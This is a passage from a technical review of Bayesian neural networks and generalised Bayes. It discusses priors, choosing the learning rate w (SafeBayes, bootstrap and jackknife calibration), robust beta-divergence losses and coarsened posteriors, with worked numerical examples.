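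For ocean currents in the Gulf of Mexico, where the kernel encodes physical properties of fluid motion, the function-space Laplace method had a better log-likelihood than the plain Gaussian process (0.28 against −0.51) but a larger squared error. The earlier variational method did worse than the Gaussian process on both measures. Cinquin and Bamler suggest that the kernel already described the currents so well that the network's inductive biases only hurt performance. Rochussen and Fortuin object more broadly that a Gaussian process prior turns Bayesian deep learning into approximate Gaussian process inference and loses the layered representations that make networks useful.

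Photographs are the opposite case, because networks do well on them and nobody has a convincing kernel for them. On FashionMNIST, the function-space Laplace method had a calibration error of 0.018, compared with 0.016 for a single conventionally trained network. Both groups tested image classification only on MNIST and FashionMNIST, so it is still unclear how useful these methods are for large image models.

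Scientific applications are a more natural use for priors on functions. The software library *laplax* (2025) includes the function-space Laplace method for problems where researchers know something about the domain or its boundaries. *Functional-prior-based approaches to Bayesian PDE-constrained inversion using physics-informed neural networks* (2026) puts a Gaussian process prior on a network's outputs to infer physical quantities that vary across space. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) uses Bayesian neural networks with a prior based on a Gaussian process to infer the parameters of simulators. The researchers also ran a version with the prior at a hundredth of its usual weight, so they did not rely entirely on it.

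### Letting the training data set the scale

Someone without a kernel can let the data choose the prior. Empirical Bayes picks the settings ψ that maximise the marginal likelihood,

p(D; ψ) = ∫ p(D | θ) p(θ; ψ) dθ,

which is the probability of the training data averaged over the prior. A prior that is too narrow excludes the weights that fit, and one that is too wide spreads its probability over weights that don't.

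The procedure uses the same data twice, first to choose the prior and then to update it. Whether this causes overconfidence depends on how precisely the data determine ψ. Suppose several unknown means each have prior variance α² and one observation yᵢ with noise variance 1. Each observation has total variance α² + 1, so the marginal likelihood is highest when α² equals the average of yᵢ² minus 1, or zero if that is negative. If the true α² is 1 and there are 1,000 means, the estimate falls within 0.18 of the truth in 95% of datasets. With five means, the estimate is zero in 22% of datasets, and the posterior then has zero width.

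The danger is greater for combinations of weights that the data don't inform. In the model with two weights, every training input was (1, 1), so the data informed only the sum θ₁ + θ₂. The average observation has variance 2α² + 1/n under the model. If 10,000 observations average 0.1, the marginal likelihood is highest at α² ≈ 0.005. The 95% interval for the difference θ₁ − θ₂ then shrinks from ±2.77 under the standard prior to ±0.20. Because both weights share the variance α², fitting it to a small sum also narrows the prior on the difference, which could be much larger. Forecasts for shifted inputs such as (1, −1), which depend on the difference, become overconfident.

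For networks, the marginal likelihood has to be approximated. Alexander Immer and colleagues showed in 2021 how to do this with a Laplace approximation and adjust the prior variances during training. In regression tests with the same sampler, Tran and colleagues found that their matched prior consistently did better than variances chosen this way. Sam, Pukdee and colleagues also found little benefit in *Bayesian Neural Networks with Domain Knowledge Priors* (2024). Tuning the variances by the marginal likelihood changed accuracy on an altered version of MNIST from 76.4% to 76.5%, with a standard error of 0.7. Cinquin and colleagues add that the exact calculation is possible only for small networks, and that the method has known problems with normalisation layers.

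### Pretrained weights as a prior

A prior can be learned from a separate dataset, which avoids using the same data twice. In 2022, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues proposed fitting an approximate posterior to a large source task, rescaling it and using it as the prior for a new task. According to Sam and colleagues, networks with such priors consistently outperformed ordinary Bayesian networks and ensembles in accuracy, uncertainty estimation and data efficiency.

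The rescaling is essential. Suppose the mean to be estimated is 2 in the source task and 3 in the target task. The source data give a posterior centered at 2 with variance 0.01, and four target observations with noise variance 1 average 3. With the source posterior as the prior, the new posterior has mean 2.04 and standard deviation 0.10, so the true value is nearly ten standard deviations away. Multiplying the prior variance by 100 gives a posterior with mean 2.80 and standard deviation 0.45, which puts the true value within half a standard deviation of the mean.

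The prior does contain knowledge here, because it is based on which weights worked on a related problem. But the multiplier represents how much the two tasks differ, which cannot be estimated from the source data alone. If the source and target datasets overlap, the shared observations are again counted twice. For example, if the source data are an exact copy of the target data and the original prior is flat, a 95% interval for a mean contains the true mean only 83% of the time.

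### Rules written as losses

Sam and colleagues start from rules that experts can state. A loss φ(θ, x) measures how badly the network with weights θ breaks a rule at input x. For a double pendulum with friction, for example, φ is the amount by which the predicted next state has more energy than the current one. The prior is

p(θ | rule) ∝ p(θ) ∏ exp(−φ(θ, xᵢ)²/(2τ²)),

where the product runs over unlabelled inputs and τ sets how strictly the rule applies. Variational inference then approximates this distribution by a normal one that allows some correlations between the weights, and the approximation becomes the prior for the labelled data.

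The altered MNIST images contain a background patch whose relation to the labels changes between training and testing. The rule is to ignore the background, so φ measures how strongly the output responds to background pixels. With this prior, accuracy was 78.2%, against 76.4% for an isotropic Gaussian and 75.5% for a prior matched to a Gaussian process by Tran and colleagues' method. An ordinary kernel cannot easily encode this rule. On the pendulum, violations of the energy rule fell by a factor of about 13, although the prediction error was slightly higher. For predicting treatment in intensive care, a clinical rule made almost no difference. These comparisons measured accuracy and how well the predictions followed the rules, so they give no direct evidence about calibration.

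The prior's strength is harder to justify than its content. Suppose τ = 1 and a network breaks the rule by 0.1 at every input. Its prior probability falls by a factor of about 150 with 1,000 unlabelled inputs and 5 × 10²¹ with 10,000, although the expert's belief is the same in both cases. Sam and colleagues use a further tuning parameter to balance the prior against the labelled data, but the rule does not determine its value, so the amount of confidence is still a choice.

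### Learning the prior from related datasets

Rochussen and Fortuin learn the prior from many datasets from similar problems. They split each dataset into context points, which the network may learn from, and target points, which it must predict. For each layer, an auxiliary network converts every context point into an artificial observation with its own noise level. The layer's posterior, given the weights of the layers before it, then follows from the exact formulas for linear regression. Training adjusts the auxiliary networks and the weight prior together to predict the target points well and approximate the posterior accurately.

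Priors trained on sawtooth functions, step functions or artificial heart signals generated random networks whose functions were almost indistinguishable from the real ones. A prior trained on MNIST produced many recognisable digits. Each prior was an ordinary normal distribution over the weights, with means and covariances that nobody could have written down. So even if Knoblauch and colleagues are right that people cannot specify a principled weight prior, a good one may still exist.

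This approach also comes closest to meeting the condition for exact Bayesian calibration, because the prior describes a real population of functions if past and future tasks come from the same source. A realistic prior matters most for inputs unlike the training data. In the earlier rainfall test, for example, Rochussen and Fortuin withheld all observations from Switzerland, so forecasts there depended heavily on the prior.

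But a prior learned from few datasets can be badly overconfident. Suppose each task has a mean drawn from the same normal distribution, and an analyst estimates that distribution by maximum likelihood from tasks whose means are known exactly. The estimated distribution's 95% interval contains the next task's mean 54% of the time after two tasks and 89% after ten.

When Rochussen and Fortuin learned the whole prior from data to predict the age of abalone, a type of shellfish, the model overfitted. They trained on one dataset of males and one of females, then tested on infants. The best version learned 80% of the prior and kept standard settings for the rest. Infants may also differ from adults in ways that no number of adult datasets would reveal. In a second test, with ten training datasets of gene activity in different groups of cells, learning 50% of the prior worked best. Rochussen and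 Fortuin say that the case of a single dataset remains unsolved and that their method scales poorly to wide networks.

### Simulators as priors

If real datasets are scarce, a simulator can generate as many as necessary. For each dataset, it draws parameters from a distribution and then generates data from them. A network learns to predict held-out points from the rest of each dataset. Its average log loss is lowest when it outputs the posterior predictive, because log loss is a proper scoring rule. After training, it can approximate Bayesian inference on a new dataset in a single pass. The simulator's distribution over parameters serves as the prior, so nobody has to write down a prior over the network's weights.

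*A Metalearned Neural Circuit for Nonparametric Bayesian Inference* (2023) describes a recurrent network trained in this way on sequences from a clustering model in which the number of groups can grow. Changing that model's prior changes the training sequences and therefore the network's inferences. *Simulation Priors for Data-Efficient Deep Learning* (2025) combines a prior on functions with approximate inference on their values at a finite set of inputs. Such inference is difficult with many simulators. One can draw functions from them, but *Generalized Matheron Variational Implicit Processes* (2026) notes that one can rarely compute the probability density of those functions.

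A simulator can encode detailed scientific knowledge about how a system behaves. It also fixes the likelihood, so its noise can be wrong even if its distribution over parameters is right. Suppose a simulator draws means from a wide distribution and always adds noise of variance 1, but the real data have variance 4. A network trained perfectly on these simulations would give forecasts as overconfident as those of the earlier normal model with unit variance. More simulated datasets would not help, and the network would look perfectly calibrated in any test on simulated data. If the simulator also varied the noise variance, say between ¼ and 16, the network could learn to estimate it from each dataset and would widen its forecasts to match.

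## Generalised Bayes and the weight given to the data

Even an excellent prior cannot correct a likelihood that assumes the wrong amount of noise. Generalised Bayes changes the update by replacing the negative log-likelihood with a loss the analyst chooses and multiplying that loss by a learning rate w, which sets the weight of the data relative to the prior. A well-chosen w can restore the coverage of parameter intervals, but it helps forecasts much less.

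### Bayes' rule as a minimisation

Let Q be any distribution over the parameter θ, with density q, and score it by

F(Q) = E_Q[ℓ(θ, D)] + KL(Q, prior),

where ℓ(θ, D) is a loss summed over the observations. The first term is small if Q favours parameters that fit the data, and the second is small if Q stays close to the prior. Writing out the Kullback-Leibler divergence gives

F(Q) = ∫ q(θ) log[ q(θ) / (p(θ) exp(−ℓ(θ, D))) ] dθ = KL(Q, Q*) − log Z.

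Here Q* has density p(θ) exp(−ℓ(θ, D))/Z. The constant Z makes this density integrate to 1. Since Z does not depend on Q, and a KL divergence is zero only when its two distributions are equal, Q* is the minimiser. If the loss is −log p(D | θ), then Q* is the ordinary posterior.

For example, suppose two hypotheses have prior probability ½ each and give the data probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Keeping the prior unchanged scores 0.92, and so does putting all the probability on the better hypothesis. Bayes' rule gives that hypothesis a probability of 0.8 and scores 0.69, the lowest value possible.

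Zellner derived Bayes' rule from a balance of this kind in 1988, as Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif (2026) recount in *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules*. In *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013) later allowed any loss for which Z is finite. Statisticians call the resulting distribution a Gibbs posterior.

In the earlier example of waiting times at a clinic, a model with Laplace noise converged on the median, which was a mistake for an analyst who wanted the mean. An analyst who wants the median can use the loss |y − θ| directly. The update formula is then the same as under Laplace noise with unit scale, but the analyst doesn't have to claim that waiting times follow a Laplace distribution.

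### The coherence argument

Bissiri and colleagues justify the KL penalty by requiring coherence, which means that updating on one observation and then on another should give the same result as updating on both at once. The Gibbs posterior is coherent because the losses add, so their exponentials multiply.

With penalties other than the KL divergence, the result can depend on whether the analyst updates on the observations together or one at a time. Suppose two hypotheses start at 50% each, and each of two observations gives the first hypothesis a loss of 0 and the second a loss of 1. With the KL penalty, the first hypothesis ends at 88% either way. Now replace the KL divergence with ½ Σ (q − p)²/p, where p and q are the old and new probabilities. The minimiser multiplies each old probability by 1, plus the average loss under p, minus that hypothesis's own loss. Updating on both observations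 together takes the first hypothesis to 100%, while updating on them one at a time takes it to 75% and then 94%. Bissiri and colleagues prove that, within a broad class of divergences, only the KL divergence always gives the same result both ways.

The argument settles the form of the update but not its scale. Multiplying the loss by any positive constant w gives

p(θ) exp(−w ℓ(θ, D)),

which is equally coherent as long as w stays fixed. An analyst who chooses a new w after each batch of data loses this property, because the weight given to the first batch then depends on the second. Every method below that estimates w from the data makes this compromise if the analyst repeats it as data arrive.

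### What the posterior means when no model is true

A posterior probability usually means a degree of belief that a parameter value is the true one, but this interpretation fails if no value is true. Bissiri and colleagues define the target as the value that minimises the expected loss under the unknown distribution of the data. With log loss, this value brings the model closest to that distribution in KL divergence. The prior then expresses beliefs about which value is the minimiser, and the posterior expresses those beliefs updated by the data, whether or not the model is correct.

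This interpretation defines the target clearly, but a person must still have beliefs about it. For a neural network, the prior would have to describe which weights minimise the expected loss, and nobody knows more about those weights than about the "true" ones. Generalised Bayes therefore does not solve the elicitation problem. Jewson adds that the optimisation argument does not guarantee meaningful uncertainty, since it supports every value of w equally. *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026) distinguishes posteriors that represent beliefs from those that serve a decision, and treats w as part of how the decision is specified.

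For a correct log-likelihood, probability theory fixes the data's weight w at 1. Other losses have no natural scale. If an analyst records patients' waiting times in seconds instead of minutes, every absolute loss becomes 60 times as large, and with w = 1 the data affect the posterior as if each patient had been counted 60 times. The same change of units only adds a constant to a log-likelihood, and the constant cancels when the posterior is normalised.

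The learning rate w also determines how strongly the data change the odds between two parameter values. The log odds change by w times the difference in their losses. If one candidate for the median has a total loss 5 minutes lower than another, the data multiply the odds in its favour by 148 with w = 1 and by 1.6 with w = 0.1. Bissiri and colleagues point out that someone who could state the right factor for one such comparison would fix w. Eliciting this one number about the strength of evidence is far more realistic than eliciting a million weights.

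### One weight, several kinds of coverage

In the running example, a normal model with variance 1 is fitted to data whose true variance is 4. With a flat prior and learning rate w, the posterior for the mean is normal with mean ȳ and variance 1/(wn), but ȳ varies around the true mean with variance 4/n. Setting w = ¼ makes the two variances equal and raises the coverage of the 95% interval from 67% to 95%.

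The forecast hardly changes. With 100 observations, its 95% interval still covers only 68% of new observations, as it did with Müller's correction. The forecast would have the right variance only if w were 1/304. With a flat prior, this weight is equivalent to the temperature of 304 computed earlier, which made the interval for the mean far too wide.

Suppose each observation also records a second, independent quantity z, whose variance is 1, as the model assumes. No single w then gives 95% intervals the correct coverage for both the mean of y and the mean of z. With w = 1, the intervals cover the mean of y 67% of the time and the mean of z 95% of the time. With w = ½, the figures are 83% and 99.4%. With w = ¼, coverage is 95% for the mean of y but 99.99% for the mean of z, whose interval is twice as wide as it should be.

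### SafeBayes

Grünwald and van Ommen developed SafeBayes for the regression problem described earlier, in which the posterior spread over many wrong coefficients because their average could imitate unequal noise. The method uses a fixed list of learning rates, starting at 1 and falling by a constant factor. For each learning rate w on the list, the analyst does the following.

1. Compute the posterior with learning rate w from the first i − 1 observations.
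2. Find the log loss of each parameter value on observation i, and average these losses over the posterior.
3. Repeat for every i and add up the results.

SafeBayes selects the w with the smallest total. In step 2, it computes the log loss for each parameter value and then averages the losses, whereas ordinary Bayesian model selection averages the forecasts before taking the logarithm. If two equally probable parameter values give an outcome probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their averaged forecast has a log loss of 0.69, but the average of their separate losses is 1.20. If both give it 0.5, the two figures are the same. SafeBayes therefore penalises a posterior whose parameter values give different forecasts, even when their average predicts well. Grünwald and van Ommen found that scoring the averaged forecast instead selects a w close to 1 and does not fix the regression.

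In one version of the polynomial experiment, half the points lay exactly at the origin and the true function was zero. With 100 points, SafeBayes selected a w of about 0.4 and gave a good fit, while ordinary Bayesian inference overfitted. Across the experiments, SafeBayes did much better than ordinary inference when the model was wrong and hardly worse when the model was right.

The theory behind the method looks for a w small enough that

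E[(p(y | θ)/p(y | θ*))^w] ≤ 1 for every θ,

where θ* is the KL-closest parameter and the average is over the true distribution. Wu and Martin (2020) explain in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* that when the expression is below 1, the generalised posterior equals the ordinary posterior of a hypothetical model that is not misspecified. In the running example, the left side is exp((4w² − w)(θ − μ)²/2), so the condition holds exactly when w is at most ¼.

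However, SafeBayes does not find this value. With a flat prior, the posterior mean is ȳ for every w, and lowering w only widens the posterior around it. This raises the average loss in step 2, so SafeBayes selects w = 1 and coverage for the mean stays at 67%. Grünwald and van Ommen designed the method to detect a posterior that fails to concentrate, but the posterior in the running example does concentrate.

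The computation is also heavy. Testing ten learning rates on 1,000 observations requires 10,000 posteriors, which is realistic only when each has a simple formula. Labarthe reduced this number by predicting blocks of links in a graph instead of single links. On a dolphin network, the selected w stayed at 0.3 when the number of blocks and the size of the initial training set changed. But this version scores the averaged forecast within each block, which is closer to the criterion that failed in the regression problem. Its choices of w therefore do not have the same justification.

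### Matching information or coverage

Holmes and Walker proposed in 2017 to set w so that the expected information gained from an observation is the same as it would be if the model were correct. They measure information by the squared slope of the log-likelihood, averaged over the prior. In the running example this gives

w = √((1 + b)/(4 + b)),

where b is the average squared distance between the true mean and a draw from the prior. This value lies between ½ and 1 for every prior, so in large samples coverage for the mean is at most 83%. With a standard normal prior and a true mean of zero, w is 0.63 and coverage is 78%.

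Lyddon and colleagues matched a different kind of information in 2019, using a form of the bootstrap, which estimates sampling variation by reweighting the observed data. In the notation used earlier for the sandwich covariance, where V is the curvature of the expected log-likelihood and J the covariance of the score, their rule is

w = tr(V J⁻¹ V) / tr(V),

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With one parameter this is V/J, or ¼ in the running example. With the second quantity z included, it is (¼ + 1)/2 = 0.625, which gives coverage of 78% for the mean of y and 98.7% for the mean of z.

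A method that Syring and Martin also published in 2019 chooses w by targeting coverage directly. For a trial value of w, the analyst draws many bootstrap datasets from the original data, computes a posterior for each, and counts how often the 95% region contains the original estimate. If this happens too rarely, w is too high and the analyst lowers it. The chosen w depends on the region used. It is ¼ for the interval for the mean of y and about 0.36 for a joint region for the means of y and z. At the joint region's value of w, the separate intervals have coverage of 90% and 99.9%.

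Wu and Martin compared these three methods and SafeBayes in simulations. In the normal model with a wrong variance, coverage stayed near 95% for bootstrap calibration and the Lyddon rule, but fell far below that for the other two as the misspecification grew. A harder test used linear regressions in which the noise depended on one of the inputs, with 100 to 400 observations and 1,000 datasets for each setting. All four methods did well when the noise varied mildly, but only bootstrap calibration reached 95% when it varied a lot. Heavy-tailed noise was much less of a problem, although the Lyddon rule gave somewhat low coverage.

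Every method failed badly in another test, in which Wu and Martin estimated the smallest improvement in a diagnostic measure, such as blood pressure, at which patients tend to report feeling better. They used a logistic regression whose curve had the wrong shape. Coverage was poor under severe misspecification, and even under mild misspecification it worsened as the sample grew. This is expected when the posterior has the wrong centre, since w mainly changes its width. When they replaced the likelihood with a loss that counts misclassified patients and is minimised at the threshold itself, bootstrap calibration achieved 95% coverage, but SafeBayes still chose too large a w. The loss needs to be chosen before w because it determines the value on which the posterior converges.

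### Newer ways to choose or replace w

If the loss is never negative, putting a prior on w and learning it from the same data, as a Bayesian might prefer, favours ignoring the data. This is because exp(−wℓ) can only fall as w rises, so the integral Z is largest at w = 0, where the data have no influence. Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif show the same result for possibility functions, which grade how plausible each parameter value is without requiring the grades to sum to 1.

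Lee, Liu and Nicholls (2025), in *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference*, avoid this by using held-out data. They compute posteriors for θ from the training data at many values of w, score how well each predicts the held-out data, and combine the scores with a prior on w to get a posterior for w, which shows how uncertain the choice of w is. They propose two scores. "Pooled" calibration uses the joint probability of all the held-out observations and favours a posterior with high density at the KL-closest parameter. "Product" calibration multiplies the probabilities of the separate observations and favours good individual forecasts.

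The two scores can lead to very different choices of w. In the running example with a flat prior, suppose the average of 100 training observations is 0.2 away from the true mean, which is a typical error, and there is a huge amount of held-out data. Pooled calibration then gives w = ¼, and product calibration gives w = 1/304. The pooled choice also depends heavily on luck when there is only one parameter. If the training average had been off by 0.05, pooled calibration would have given w = 4, and an error of 0.4 would have given w = 1/16. With many parameters, such errors would partly average out. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, which included a large text-analysis problem, the method found optimal or nearly optimal settings.

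Tanaka (2026), in *Learning Rate Selection for Generalized Posteriors via Infinitesimal-Jackknife Variance Matching*, aims at the same value as bootstrap calibration but needs far less computation. The analyst fits one posterior at a trial learning rate w₀ and picks a quantity g to calibrate. Let U be the posterior variance of g, and let ξᵢ be the posterior covariance between g and the loss on observation i, which measures how much that observation pulls on g. The sampling variance of the estimate is then approximately

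W = w₀² Σ (ξᵢ − ξ̄)²,

and the new learning rate is w₀U/W. In the running example with w₀ = 1 and g equal to the mean, ξᵢ is −(yᵢ − ȳ)/n. This makes W about 4/n, while U is 1/n, so a single step gives w = ¼.

Tanaka's method requires two posterior fits, whereas bootstrap calibration required a median of roughly 1,000 to 10,000 in the same experiments, depending on the design. Its intervals generally had coverage close to 95% and were about as long as those from the bootstrap. In quantile regression, which estimates a chosen percentile of the outcome, coverage was too low in finite samples. Tanaka also stresses that the right w differs between quantities. The mean of y needs ¼ and the mean of z needs 1, so an analyst who wants both intervals must fit two posteriors.

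Tamano and Tomo (2025), in *Location-Scale Calibration for Generalized Posteriors*, correct the posterior after sampling instead of searching for the right w. They draw parameters at any convenient w, then use a matrix to stretch the draws around their centre so that their covariance equals the sandwich covariance. They can also move the centre. In the example with two quantities, with w = 1, the matrix doubles the deviations for the mean of y and leaves those for the mean of z unchanged, so both intervals have 95% coverage. A single w could give the draws the sandwich covariance only if J were proportional to V.

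They prove that, in large samples, the corrected draws have the right distribution for every w in a fixed interval. In a regression with clustered observations and a loss that limits the influence of outliers, coverage and interval width stayed stable as w varied over orders of magnitude. The proof assumes a fixed number of parameters and an invertible curvature matrix, so it does not apply to the full set of weights in an overparameterised network.

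The methods compare as follows for the running example with 100 observations.

| Method | Target | Main cost | Resulting w |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeBayes | Low average loss of single parameter values | A posterior for every w and every observation | 1 |
| Holmes and Walker | Information gain | Simple averages over prior and data | ½ to 1 |
| Lyddon and colleagues | Bootstrap information | Estimates of V and J | ¼ |
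| Syring and Martin | Coverage of a chosen region | Thousands of posterior fits | ¼ |
| Lee and colleagues, pooled | Density at the KL-closest parameter | Held-out data and a grid of posteriors | ¼ after a typical error |
| Lee and colleagues, product | Forecasts of single observations | Held-out data and a grid of posteriors | About 1/304 |
| Tanaka | Variance of one quantity | Two posterior fits | ¼ |
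| Tamano and Tomo | Covariance of all parameters | One posterior fit, with estimates of V and J | Any |

### When w stops mattering for forecasts

The small effect of w on the forecast in the running example is typical. McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) prove in *Predictive performance of power posteriors* that, as data accumulate, the forecasts from all learning rates in a fixed positive range become indistinguishable, because they all approach the forecast of the single best-fitting (KL-closest) parameter value. The proof mainly requires that the forecast change smoothly with the parameter near that value and that the posterior concentrate there. The model does not have to be correct.

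If the model is correct, w = 1 is still best on average, but only slightly. For 100 observations from a normal distribution with known variance, the expected KL divergence from the true distribution to the forecast is 0.0050 at w = 1, 0.0052 at w = ¼ and 0.0050 at w = 4. Choosing w by cross-validation is therefore unreliable. In simulations with few observations, McLatchie and colleagues found that leave-one-out cross-validation mostly selected w = 0, which ignores the data, or an infinite w, which ignores parameter uncertainty.

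With little data, w can matter a lot. An event with probability 0.6 has a 6.4% chance of never occurring in three independent trials. When that happens, the best-fitting parameter assigns the event zero probability, and any finite w would give a better forecast. A small w also helps when the prior is very accurate. These exceptions fade as the sample grows, and so does the advantage of a small w in Grünwald and van Ommen's regression problem.

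The theorem implies that if the best-fitting parameter gives miscalibrated forecasts, so does every learning rate in the range. The theorem excludes learning rates that shrink so quickly as n grows that the posterior never concentrates. It therefore does not cover the rate that corrected the forecast in the running example, 1/304, which equals 1/(3n + 4).

In 2021 Wu and Martin proposed a different correction, described by McLatchie and colleagues, that uses the power w in the forecast as well as in the posterior. In the running example, raising the normal density to the power ¼ and rescaling it gives a normal density with variance 4. The forecast then has variance 4 + 4/n, which is exactly right. This works because the model's only fault is a constant error in the variance. It would not help if the model's noise variance were too small at some inputs and too large at others.

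McLatchie and colleagues say that Bayesian neural networks never meet the conditions of their theorem, because the posterior over weights cannot concentrate on a single setting. They still suggest that the cold posterior effect is an instance of the same phenomenon. The theorem could help explain why a network's performance barely changes once the posterior is sharp, but not why it improves so much between T = 1 and T = 1/10.

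The earlier linear model shows why w can still matter in a network. A direction with eigenvalue λ = 0.1 kept 91% of its prior variance. Raising w to 100 would leave only 9%, so forecasts that depend on this direction would change considerably. More data of the same kind would raise λ and reduce the effect of changing w, but an overparameterised network can have many directions that the data barely inform. In a direction where λ is zero, w has no effect.

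### Why theory favours w below 1 and networks often prefer T below 1

A learning rate below 1 flattens the posterior, while a temperature below 1 sharpens it. Most work on generalised Bayes recommends flattening, but many experiments with networks favour sharpening. The conflict comes from differences in the model's faults, the measure of success and the method of changing the posterior.

A wrong likelihood does not always call for w below 1. For one parameter, setting w to V/J restores coverage. This is ¼ if the true variance is four times the assumed one, but 4 if it is a quarter of the assumed one. Jewson explains that researchers have concentrated on w below 1 because they are mainly concerned about overconfidence. The suspected faults in image classification, such as data augmentation, mostly cause underconfidence, which w above 1 would partly correct.

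Success is also measured differently in the two literatures. One uses coverage of a parameter, which depends on the width of its posterior, whereas experiments on cold posteriors usually measure accuracy or log loss on test data. SafeBayes has a third goal, which is to find a posterior whose individual members predict well.

Temperature also acts on the prior. Suppose that, in the earlier model with two weights and every training input at (1, 1), the true noise variance is 4 instead of the assumed 1, and the prior variance of each weight is 100 although the true weights have variance 1. In large samples, the posterior variance of θ₁ + θ₂ is four times too small, which T = 4 would correct. The posterior variance of θ₁ − θ₂ is 100 times too large, which would need T = 0.01. A researcher would therefore want a warmer posterior after checking intervals for the function at familiar inputs, but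 a much colder one after checking forecasts at (1, −1). Setting w = ¼ and the prior variance to 1 corrects both variances, although the assumed noise in each forecast would still be too small.

A crude approximation can add a preference for cooling that has nothing to do with the model, as mean-field inference does at familiar inputs.

Some researchers have also searched only part of the range of possible weights. SafeBayes searches only values of w up to 1, so it cannot show that a likelihood deserves more weight. Cheng and colleagues tested temperatures from 1 downwards, so they could not have found an optimum above 1. Izmailov and colleagues tested temperatures on both sides of 1 on film reviews, and T = 1 gave the best accuracy and log loss.

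## Robust losses and penalties that discount a bad prior

Changing the learning rate w widens or narrows a posterior, but it does not change which observations count most, and it cannot weaken a bad prior without also narrowing the posterior. Robust updating changes the other parts of the variational form of Bayes' rule. It replaces the loss to guard against a wrong likelihood, and the penalty for departing from the prior to guard against a wrong prior.

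### A loss that limits outliers

Under log loss, an observation pulls harder on a normal mean the further away it lies. The most widely used robust alternative comes from the β-divergence, also called the density-power divergence. With exponent b = β − 1, the loss is

ℓ(θ, y) = −p(y | θ)^b / b + (1/(1 + b)) ∫ p(z | θ)^(1+b) dz.

As b approaches 0, the β-divergence loss becomes the log loss, apart from a constant. The integral stops the model from lowering its loss just by concentrating its density around a few observations. The β-divergence needs only the model's density. Jewson points out that some other robust divergences, such as the Hellinger distance, also require an estimate of the data's density, which restricts them to low-dimensional problems.

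For a normal model with variance 1, the integral does not depend on the mean θ. Differentiating the first term shows that an observation at distance r = y − θ pulls on the mean in proportion to

r × exp(−br²/2).

Under log loss the pull is r, so the exponential is the weight that the robust loss gives to the observation. With b = 0.5, this weight is 0.78 for a point one standard deviation out and 0.002 for a point five out.

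Some of the discounted observations are good, so the estimate is less precise when the model is right. For a normal mean, its variance rises by a factor of (1 + b)³/(1 + 2b)^1.5. According to Jewson, such losses usually give up some efficiency in exchange for robustness.

| Exponent b | Weight at 1 standard deviation | Weight at 5 | Weight at 10 | Extra variance if the model is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
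| 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.007 | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.002 | below 0.001 | 19% |
| 1 | 0.61 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 54% |

An exponent of 0.1 therefore protects well against extreme outliers with almost no loss of efficiency. Protecting against nearer outliers sacrifices more efficiency. In the earlier example, 97% of the observations were standard normal and 3% lay near 10, and log loss moved the estimated mean to 0.3. With b = 0.5, the mean shifts by less than a billionth. If the 3% lay at 3 instead, the robust estimate would be 0.018 and the log-loss estimate 0.09.

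The loss also limits how much a single observation can change the odds between two parameter values. With b = 0.5 and w = 1, that limit is a factor of 3.5. In the simplified borehole example, one spike to 8 raised the odds of a new rock layer to 58 billion to one. Under the robust loss, the odds after the spike are at most 1 to 28. Several more readings near 8 would still establish a real change. On the actual well-log record, Knoblauch and colleagues found that the robust version avoided the false change points that ordinary Bayesian inference added.

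The same loss works for classifiers trained on data with some wrong labels. Suppose a two-class network gives the recorded label a probability of 1%, probably because the label is a mistake. Under log loss, the pull on that class's score is 0.99, about twice the 0.5 from an image whose label gets a probability of 50%. With b = 0.5 the pulls are 0.11 and 0.35, so the image with the suspect label has less than a third as much influence as the other. A correctly labelled but unusual image also loses influence if its label gets a low probability, because the loss treats it the same way as a mislabelled one.

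### Why robustness to outliers is not calibration

The running example has no outliers, but a point two true standard deviations from the mean is four of the model's standard deviations away, so with b = 0.5 it gets a weight of only 0.02. The robust estimate of the mean has variance 9.7/n, compared with 4/n for the plain average. At w = 1, the 95% interval around the robust estimate covers the true mean 93% of the time, up from 67%, mostly because the interval is so wide. With 100 observations it extends 0.56 on either side, compared with 0.39 for a correctly calibrated interval around the plain average. The forecast still uses a noise variance of 1, so its 95% interval contains only 69% of new observations.

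If the model also estimates the variance, the robust loss reduces the influence of outliers, as intended. In the earlier example, where 3% of the data had variance 101, log loss gives an estimated variance of 4 and a forecast interval of ±3.92, which contains 98% of new observations. With b = 0.5, the estimated variance is about 1.03 and the interval is ±1.99, which contains 95% of the ordinary observations but 93% of all observations. An analyst who regards the outliers as recording errors should prefer the narrower interval, but one who will face outliers again in use has reason to worry that it covers too few observations.

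Test scores can hide this difference. In the units used earlier, the robust forecast has an average log loss of 3.90 on new data that include outliers, compared with 2.39 for the other forecast. A researcher who judges robust methods by log loss on contaminated test data may reject one that is working as intended.

### Coarsened posteriors

In 2018, Jeffrey Miller and David Dunson took a different approach to likelihood errors. Their coarsened posterior conditions on the model having produced data close to the observed data, whereas ordinary Bayesian inference conditions on an exact match.

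For a normal mean with variance 1, the method has a simple form. Let x̄ be the average of the data that the model produced, and ȳ the average of the data that the analyst sees after some corruption. The KL divergence between the two corresponding normal distributions is (x̄ − ȳ)²/2. Suppose the analyst tolerates a divergence up to some unknown limit, with an exponential prior of mean 1/a on that limit. The probability that the divergence falls below the limit is

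exp(−a(x̄ − ȳ)²/2),

which has the shape of a normal density with variance 1/a. Since x̄ varies around θ with variance 1/n, the observed average varies around θ with variance 1/n + 1/a. Raising the likelihood to the power

w = a/(a + n)

gives the same result. In more general models, this power is an approximation.

This w shrinks as data accumulate, so the effective number of observations never exceeds a. With 3% of the data near 10, the estimated mean of 0.3 has a KL divergence of 0.045 from the correct value of 0, so an analyst who expected about that much corruption would set a to 22. After 10,000 observations, the coarsened 95% interval runs from −0.12 to 0.72, while the ordinary one runs from 0.28 to 0.32. The coarsened interval includes the correct value but is still centred on 0.3, whereas a robust loss would also have moved the centre towards 0.

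### Generalized Variational Inference

Knoblauch and colleagues combine both kinds of change in Generalized Variational Inference. The analyst chooses a loss ℓ, a divergence D and a family of distributions, and the posterior is the member Q of that family that minimises

E_Q[Σ ℓ(θ, yᵢ)] + D(Q, prior).

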